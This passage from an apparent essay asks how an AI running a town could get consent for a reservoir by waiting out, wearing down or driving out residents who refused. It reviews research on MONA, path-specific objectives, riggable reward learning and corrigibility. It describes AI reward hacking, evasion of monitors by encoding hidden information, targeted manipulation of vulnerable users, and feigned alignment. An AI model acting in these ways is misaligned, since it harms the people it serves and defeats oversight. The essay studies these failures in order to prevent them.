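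Singh also borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. Someone who acts without the other person's true consent does wrong, while someone who acts without believing they have consent is culpable. A digging agent that never heard about a withdrawal does wrong but may not be culpable, though whoever designed the system without a register might be.

Singh wants designers to verify in advance that agents respect an absence of consent, rather than leave the question to courts afterwards. But the proposed criteria test whether people have consented, and Singh doesn't say how long a refusal should stay in force. The consent of a town of willing newcomers could meet every criterion if the AI held no power over the residents.

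Singh's discussion of John Locke includes a warning about newcomers. Locke held that a government needs each person's consent, but he treated living in a country as tacit consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this leaves people who consent and people who don't in the same position. A rule that treated moving to the town as agreement to its plans would have the same fault.

### A veto that arrives too late

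In "Failed Utopia #4-2", a 2009 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI obeys a refusal almost at once. Its maker built it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, one of which shuts it down when 90% of humanity has asked for its death. The AI restores everyone's youth, sends the men to Mars and the women somewhere far away, and creates new partners for both. When the hero, a married man, asks it to die, the count is already 89.8%. It shuts down moments later, but its changes to the world remain.

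The AI in Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal" needs consent before it may act, but it can outlast anyone who refuses. Yudkowsky's AI may act until 90% of humanity has said no. Its maker chose the same figure as Rule B but wrongly applied it to objections after the act instead of agreement before it. If the AI had needed 90% of humanity to agree beforehand, it could not have moved anybody to Mars.

A right to stop an agent is a poor substitute for consent when the agent can finish before anyone uses that right. Read strictly, a rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it would forbid an AI from flooding a valley at all, because signing a withdrawal would not reverse the flood. A more workable reading would have the AI start with steps it can undo, such as making a small temporary pond, and ask again before it builds the dam.

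The reference population matters in the story too, where the AI counts only humans. If the rule had also counted the new partners, one for each person, the original humans would have made up half the total and could not have reached 90% even if all of them had asked for the AI's death.

### Consents gained by driving refusers out

An AI that makes refusers leave and then collects signatures from their replacements has profited from its own conduct. A designer could rule this out:

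*A consent does not count if the AI created the vacancy by causing a refuser to leave.*

Courts have applied the same principle to people. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court stopped a young man from inheriting from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will was valid and the statute had no exception for murderers. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court upheld a covenant against building on a piece of land after a developer had knowingly broken it by building thirteen homes, even though the homes could have housed people in need.

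Neglect is harder to prove than the cases involving poison and houses. Suppose the AI lets the refusers' roads decay slightly faster than the rest, which raises the rate at which refusers leave from 2% a year to 2.5%. If 5% of newcomers refuse, Rule B then allows the reservoir after about 40 years instead of 55. After ten years, about 44 of the 200 refusers would have left instead of 36. But even if the AI had done nothing wrong, there would be about a 9% chance of 44 or more leaving.

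Nobody could say which eight of the 44 the AI had driven out, so it would be hard to know which replacements' signatures to cancel. The more practical rule is to keep counting the refusal of everyone who leaves, unless an outside interviewer records that she left for her own reasons. This stops the AI from getting consent by waiting for refusers to leave, and nobody has to determine its motives. However, some people who moved away to be near their grandchildren will block the reservoir because nobody managed to interview them.

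The interviewer needs to be independent of the AI, have access to its maintenance and housing decisions, and have the authority to stop construction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* identifies similar requirements for oversight in general and notes that another party may control the logs an overseer needs. It also describes a conflict between tracing what an agent did and protecting people's privacy. That conflict is acute here because an auditor needs a list of refusers and their addresses to protect them, and the AI would need the same list to target them.

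A secret ballot would resolve much of that conflict. An outside body would hold the list and tell the AI only whether the rule was satisfied. The AI couldn't neglect the refusers' roads in particular if it didn't know who they were, although in a small valley it could probably guess. The AI also couldn't ask them how to improve the plan, unless the outside body passed on their reasons without their names.

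### Letting the dead govern the living

The strongest objection to long-lasting refusals is that no generation has the right to bind the next. Thomas Jefferson made this argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in under nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen.

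A standing refusal is worse than most laws in this respect, because a later majority can't repeal it. The people who refused the reservoir knew nothing about the droughts, populations or engineering of the next century. If the river dries up in year 90, the town may go without water because someone refused the reservoir in year 1 to keep a view.

Under Rule A, one such person is enough. If only one adult in a thousand would ever refuse and 20 newcomers arrive each year, 3,000 people will have answered after a century, and the chance that none has refused is about 5%. Unanimity with standing refusals would eventually forbid nearly everything that needs consent, however good. That isn't neutral between the living and the dead, since earlier generations made the town what it is without asking anybody now alive.

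A partial answer is that the rule binds the AI and not the town. If the residents want water, they can elect a council and have human engineers build the dam. The refusals of people who have died then restrict only the AI, which is much easier to defend. But this works only while people can still build dams without the AI. The AI could also get around the rule by persuading the council to build the reservoir, unless the rule covers what the AI brings about through others.

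In his reply to Jefferson, Madison pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe something in return for the improvements. An unflooded valley is such an inheritance. Leaving it unflooded also keeps both choices physically available. This is a good reason for refusals to last a long time, but it can't justify making them permanent, because a permanent refusal also takes away the choice.

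### Expiry dates

Property law reached a compromise on this centuries ago. The traditional rule against perpetuities lets owners control who gets their property after they die, but only for a limited time. Any uncertainty about who gets it must end within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the owner made the arrangement. In 2009, England replaced this formula with a fixed 125 years for most new trusts, and several American states have largely abandoned the limit.

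If a town borrowed the older formula, its refusals would all lapse 21 years after the last refuser died. With the youngest refuser aged 18, that would take about 101 years, and the AI would then still need the agreement of whoever lived there. At a γ of 0.99, the reservoir would be worth 36 units after that wait, so the AI would build the smaller project instead. At 0.999 it would be worth 90, and the AI would wait. If refusals lapsed after Jefferson's nineteen years, an agent with a γ of 0.98 would wait, but one with a γ of 0.95 would not.

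An expiry date therefore stops less patient agents but not the most patient ones, and it lets them prepare for a known date. The US Constitution protected the import of slaves from a federal ban until 1808 and forbade amending that protection any earlier. In 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The people who waited were right, which is the best argument for expiry dates, but a reservoir-building AI would also act on the first day it could.

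### Outside review and irreversible acts

The town could let an outside body cancel a refusal when the reasons for it no longer apply, instead of setting a date in advance. English law lets a tribunal discharge an old covenant on land if, among other grounds, changes in the neighbourhood have made it obsolete. A similar rule in the town would help with the person who refused in order to protect a view that a landslide has since destroyed.

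However, the AI that runs the neighbourhood can also change it. If it closes the footpath, lets the farms empty and then reports that nobody uses the valley, the refusal will look obsolete. The reviewers would have to disregard every change the AI had caused, and they couldn't be former pupils of its school. People from other towns might be suitable if they served short terms and had no reservoirs of their own at stake. But the residents would then be letting strangers decide about their valley, and the AI could still wait for more sympathetic reviewers.

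It makes more sense to reserve the strictest rules for acts that nobody can undo. A majority of current residents might be enough to approve a new bus route, because a later majority can change it back. For the reservoir, the town could let refusals stand for a lifetime plus 21 years, with outside review in an emergency. A refusal about one's own body can reasonably last longer, since no later resident acquires a claim to that body. Deciding which acts are irreversible is difficult. For example, a closed school can reopen, but the children who missed it will have grown up by then.

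Constitutions offer another protection for such acts. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so a brief surge of support isn't enough. The town could likewise require two counts exactly 25 years apart, so that the date of the first fixes the date of the second. If 12% of newcomers refuse, an AI that needs only one count can wait for one of the rare years when support reaches 90% and build then. If it needs two, the second has only about a one-in-four chance of passing even if the first passes. If 5% of newcomers refuse, the AI would probably pass both counts after about 80 years. By then the reservoir would have had very broad support for a generation, and it is less obvious that anyone should stop it.

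All these protections depend on how hard the rule is to change. If a simple majority of residents can amend it, an AI that needs 90% for the reservoir can first ask 51% to lower the threshold. The town would have to make the amendment rule at least as strict as the rule it protects, and keep the AI out of the debate about it. The cookie rules are a mild warning, since their six-month wait was shortened to four months before any website had to observe it.

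## Removing the incentive to wait

The rules so far limit how the AI may build the reservoir, but it still has an incentive to find a permitted way. A designer could instead change that incentive so that the AI gains no more by outlasting the people who refuse than by building the smaller project today. Most methods for this come from research on agents that cheat at their tasks or manipulate their users. Applying them to the town is an extrapolation, since none of the experiments involved people who refused and later died.

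### Rewarding one step at a time

An AI with a γ of 0 would take the smaller project at once, but it would run a town badly, because it would never plant a wood or dig a drain that took ten years to be worthwhile. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep some of the foresight. The agent learns only from the reward for its present step, but an overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how much the step will help later.

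In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected discounted rewards later.

Under MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + approval now.

Suppose the town's AI makes one choice a year. Building the smaller project earns 40 units this year, and leaving the valley empty earns nothing. Under ordinary training with a γ of 0.99, the distant reservoir adds 57.5 units to the value of leaving the valley empty, so the AI waits. MONA removes those 57.5 units, so the AI waits only if the overseer's approval makes up the 40-unit difference.

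Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. A multi-step reward hack requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. Waiting is part of such a hack if the designer dislikes it, because leaving the valley empty in year 1 earns nothing unless the AI builds in year 55. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But the AI still builds if the valley happens to be empty in year 55 and the consent check passes, because building earns 100 units that same year.

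### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA wrote code that passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.

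In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly by encoding nationality in the tone of its summary, which the monitor rarely detected. The MONA agent scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality.

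The remaining setting, a small grid, is the most like waiting. An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can score twice. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so only an agent that looks ahead has an incentive to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that the agent used the trick in 91.5% of games at the end of ordinary training and in none at the end of MONA training. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that already used it when training began.

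That result used an ideal overseer, calculated from the behaviour the designers wanted. Heath replaced it with a small model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run with this model, the agent again never cheated, but it did the job properly in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once, so it is still unclear whether MONA works well with a realistic overseer.

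### Overseers who would rather wait

An overseer elected by the residents might look at the empty valley, expect consent in 55 years and approve of keeping the site free. MONA would then produce the same wait as ordinary training, but a person would have chosen it. The residents could at least question that person, but the other residents would outnumber the refusers four to one.

MONA also requires the overseer to judge each step by how good it looks beforehand, not by what happens afterward. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval in the loan task on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the cheating came back because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy.

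They also warn about overseers who rely on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders in the loan task might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without telling anyone why. In the town, traders would consult mortality tables and put a high price on the empty valley because they expected the refusers to die. The overseer might see only the price.

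### Quick pressure

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. For example, the programming agent sometimes wrote code that looked up the expected answer to each test. If a step in the town lasts a year, the AI can talk to all 200 refusers, put off their road repairs and collect their signatures within one step. But if each letter is a step, somebody has to judge 2,400 letters a year. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided it is too small to do unacceptable harm.

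Judging each step is harder if the AI treats people differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Two per cent of the 200 refusers would be four people, and an inspector who interviewed 20 refusers at random would have about a 65% chance of missing all four.

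A short horizon also deprives the town of good plans that no overseer would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until the game ended and that MONA would probably never have taught it. They wrote in 2025 that the systems of that time probably did not need MONA.

One proposed compromise is to let the agent count its rewards for a fixed number of steps, with approval covering the rest. This differs from discounting because rewards beyond the cut-off don't count at all. With a γ of 0.9, a reservoir in 55 years is worth only 0.3 units, but one 200 times as valuable would be worth 61, and the AI would wait for it. With a ten-year cut-off, no reward in year 55 is large enough to make the AI wait. However, the AI would still have time for a letter-writing campaign that takes six years.

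### Leaving out gains that come through the refusers

A designer could keep the long horizon and remove only the gains the AI gets through its effect on the refusers. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for things they call delicate, which are hard to write a reward for and easy for an agent to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example, and refusals seem to be another.

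Letting a road decay increases the AI's reward by saving money and by making refusers leave, which brings the reservoir closer. To remove the second incentive, the designer works out how the refusals would develop under some default behaviour, then calculates the AI's reward as if they had developed that way, whatever the AI did to the road. The AI still gains from the savings but not from the departures.

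Whether the AI waits depends on the default. The table shows the reservoir's present value to an AI with a γ of 0.99 that could instead get 40 units from the smaller project. Driving refusers out means making them leave at 4% a year instead of 2%, which shortens the wait from 55 years to 22.

| Refusals used to calculate the reward | Waiting for normal turnover | Driving refusers out |
|---|---|---|
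| The real ones | 57.5 | 80.2 |
| Those expected under a neutral caretaker | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Today's, frozen | 0 | 0 |

The caretaker default removes the reward for driving people out but leaves the reward for waiting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) helps explain why. It describes an agent as having an incentive to control something if the agent would care how its decision affected that thing, assuming the decision's other effects stayed the same. An AI that neglects roads to drive people out has this kind of incentive. But an AI that merely waits has no effect on when the refusers die, so a method that removes incentives to control people would not stop it from waiting.

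Freezing the refusals makes waiting worthless, because the freeze ignores natural changes too. But it lasts only until the AI's next decision. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An agent trained with the person's position frozen takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and collects the 10 points.

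They consider this sensible in many cases, since the agent adapts to events without causing them. In the town, this means the AI starts building if the valley is still empty when the last refuser dies. They also warn that their method is safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning it is unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to influence it. Refusals are not stable in this sense under any rule that stops counting them when the people who refused die.

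Their main experiment used the news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. Over 100 runs, the method slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted somewhat, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The researchers had decided that winning users' loyalty was legitimate, so they protected interests but not loyalty, and the mix of users changed as fast as before. A designer could make the same omission by accident, protecting residents' opinions but forgetting to protect the mix of people who live in the town.

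### Learning what the town wants without choosing the answer

An AI might have no fixed desire for a reservoir and try to learn from the residents whether they want one. It could still prefer one answer to another, because some answers make it easier to earn rewards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls such a process riggable. The town's AI could rig its answer by choosing when to ask, since today's residents refuse and those of year 55 may agree.

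A simulation put the example on a small grid. Reaching some money earned 10 points if banking was the right career, and reaching a stethoscope earned 1 point if medicine was. Each move subtracted 0.1 points. The mother's answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent learned from whichever parent it asked first, while the other agent aimed to learn what the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its true score | The other agent's score |
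|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, with equal chances for each parent | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knew the answer but walked to the mother to make it official. Similarly, an AI that waits 55 years for a yes it has already predicted is waiting only to make that answer official.

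An agent can still gain by manipulating the answer even when its behaviour doesn't change the average answer. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program earns its reward if that colour wins. If it can swap the two rewards before the toss, it is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it will now earn the reward by losing, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore want the answer to depend only on facts that the agent can't affect. They suggest telling it to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

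The answers in the town's envelope have to be tied to a date. If the envelope contains what the residents would have said in year 55 without the AI, the AI can still wait for them to consent. If it contains what they said on the day the AI started, the AI gains nothing by waiting, but the residents can't change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

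A more recent proposal could help fill in the envelope. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that only makes predictions, and suggests asking it what would happen if its answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted the answer immediately. The town could ask a separate predictor of this kind how many residents would consent if the reservoir AI had never run the town. But the paper notes that if a hypothetical contradicts the predictor's training data, any probability may look valid. After forty years under the AI, there might be little data about what the town would be like without it.

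### Paying nothing for a refuser's absence

These methods either leave some reward for waiting or stop the AI from responding to real changes of mind. As an illustration, a designer could try a simpler rule that applies only to the AI's reward:

*The AI earns nothing extra for a consent that exists only because people who refused have gone.*

When the AI builds the reservoir, an outside auditor takes the register of answers and adds back everyone who refused and then died or left. If the share who consented is still at least 90%, the AI earns its 100 units. Otherwise it earns nothing for the reservoir.

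With 2% turnover and 5% of newcomers refusing, the town reaches 900 consents and 100 refusals in year 55. By then about 155 people who refused have gone. Counting their refusals lowers the share of consents from 90% to 78%, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for them to go at any γ, even if it doesn't discount at all. It therefore builds the smaller project today.

Unlike a standing refusal, this rule doesn't forbid the reservoir. If the valley is still free in year 55 and the residents want water, their council can order the AI to build. To make sure it obeys, the town could give it 40 units for any project the council orders. An AI that discounts the future at all would rather have 40 units now than in 55 years, so the reward gives it no reason to wait.

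The rule still rewards the AI for getting refusers to sign. If 100 of them gave in after six years of letters, the reservoir would be worth about 94 units today. Removing the gain from waiting could therefore make the AI put more effort into wearing people down, so the town would still need limits on asking.

### Who would have left anyway

Applying the phrase "only because" requires a judgment about a hypothetical town. The auditor in the example assumed that the people who had gone would still be refusing, but some of them might have changed their minds. The assumption also seems harsh on later residents. If a town's views have changed over two generations without any interference, its AI arguably should be as keen to build as it would be in a town that had always agreed.

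Under a milder version, the auditor would ignore departures that would have happened anyway. At the normal rate of 2% a year, the auditor would expect about 71 of the original 200 refusers to have gone by year 22. If the AI had raised the rate to 4% by driving people out, about 117 would have gone. The auditor would add back the other 46, which would raise the share of refusers from 10% to about 14%, and the AI would earn nothing. But an AI that waited the full 55 years without interfering would get all 100 units, so this version stops the AI from gaining by driving people out but still lets it gain by waiting.

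It also means the AI benefits if the auditor overestimates normal turnover. If the auditor thinks 2.5% of refusers would leave each year when the true figure is 2%, the AI can use neglect to make the extra 0.5% leave and start building after about 40 years. With a γ of 0.99, this raises the reservoir's value from 57.5 units to 66.9, so an AI that keeps the town's records has a reason to encourage the error.

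Even with honest records, people can disagree about what to compare the AI's decision with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of a decision by how much better off someone would have been under a default decision, and somebody has to choose that default. Suppose the town's clinic would be closed if the AI did nothing. A clinic that treats refusers badly is then a benefit compared with the closed clinic, but does harm compared with a well-run one.

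*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares how a recommender changes its users' preferences with what would happen under random recommendations, which approximate having no recommender. In its running example, both a system with a long horizon and one that looked only one step ahead pushed preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. According to the paper, this comparison will also penalise some harmless changes. Random decisions would be a strange default for a town, because they might close the clinic or dig up the graves. An average of similar towns run by people would be more sensible, as long as such towns exist.

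### When the agent wants something else

All these methods change what training rewards, but a trained agent may end up pursuing something else. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say in their blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* that their method offers no guarantees. An agent might think about its own situation and take a single step that commits its future selves to a plan. The town's AI could propose making the valley a nature reserve for sixty years. An overseer might gladly approve and the refusers might celebrate, but the site would be free when the protection ended.

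They don't think this is bound to happen, and nothing in MONA's rewards encourages it. But developers train an agent on many tasks, and it might pick up a liking for reservoirs, or for finishing projects, from any of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work suggesting that models which learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to behave worse, including by sabotaging work and pretending to share their developers' aims. A no-gain rule would have little effect on an AI that cared about the reservoir rather than its reward.

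A designer could test whether an AI is of this kind by running it through simulated towns in which waiting has no benefit. If the AI still kept the valley empty, that would be a warning. If it built the smaller project, that would be weaker evidence of safety, since an AI that recognised the test might behave differently in a real town.

### Can anyone define manipulation?

A no-gain rule still rewards the AI for getting signatures, so a designer might want to withhold the reward when the AI has manipulated people into signing. That requires a definition of manipulation, and alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether one is possible. They usually discuss manipulation as part of corrigibility, which Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) roughly describes as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control".

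Armstrong imagines a valet to an ageing billionaire who is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photograph albums, and the valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. A fair selection seems right, but it is unclear which version of the billionaire the valet should keep in control if he says he cares only about kindness and the valet knows he also likes flattery. The same problem arises if the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers inaccurately.

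Armstrong accepts that an AI could learn to avoid threats, lies and other recognisable tricks. But no list of forbidden methods will be complete if the AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. The designer would instead have to judge the result, by comparing what the person now believes or values with what they ought to believe or value. That requires working out what people truly value. Armstrong thinks corrigibility would then add little, because an AI that knew what people truly value could pursue it directly.

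Paul Christiano, whose work Armstrong was criticising, replied in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*. He agreed that nobody had precisely defined corrigibility, but thought a definition could depend on what the AI is trying to do. He would not want an AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, so he would ask it what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted to changing his values, he would tell it to stop. If it hid this, further questions would force it to tell more and more lies. Christiano thinks the difference between an AI that answers honestly and one that keeps lying is clear enough to base a definition on.

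This test seems more useful against waiting than against persuasion, because a plan to wait is easy to describe. If asked why the valley is empty, an honest AI would say that it expects the refusers to be gone in 55 years, and the town could then order it to build the smaller project. Armstrong replied to Christiano that truthful answers can mislead. The valet could say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible. Likewise, the town's AI could truthfully say that it was keeping the site available in case people changed their minds.

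The researcher Wei Dai argued that an honest AI could still mislead a user. It might sincerely offer to explain the best arguments for and against a moral view while overrating certain kinds of argument. The user could question it at length, find nothing wrong and end up with a mistaken view. Dai also asked whether the AI should answer to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano chose the current user, since only that person can correct the AI's mistakes. Dai objected that the AI can change the current user, and so change the standard it has to meet.

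For a whole town, "the current user" is the current residents, so a refuser loses her say when she dies. An AI could answer Christiano's question honestly every January, obey the majority's decision each time, and still outlast all 200 refusers. Christiano considered gradual changes in people's values a separate, lower-priority problem. He thought changes such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties might already have altered values in unwanted ways more than AI would.

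Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote MONA, also thought that corrigibility depended on motive. An AI that steers a billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because he is frugal, but not because such charities are easier for it to assess. By that standard, it could be acceptable to close the valley's footpath because of a landslide, but not to keep children from growing fond of the place. Shah conceded that this would be hard to test.

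Armstrong seems to be right about persuasion, where even an honest AI may not know how much its choice of arguments affects people. But the dispute matters less for waiting, because an auditor who adds departed refusers back to the register needs to know who refused and who has gone, not whether anybody manipulated them.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, would go further and make corrigibility the AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms argued that treating corrigibility as a limit on some other goal gives the AI reasons to resist. An AI that wanted only to keep the residents in control would not want a reservoir, so it would have no reason to wait out the people who refused. Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the idea and that there were no benchmarks or training runs for it. The AI's designer would also have to decide whether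 "the residents" included a woman who had said no and then died.
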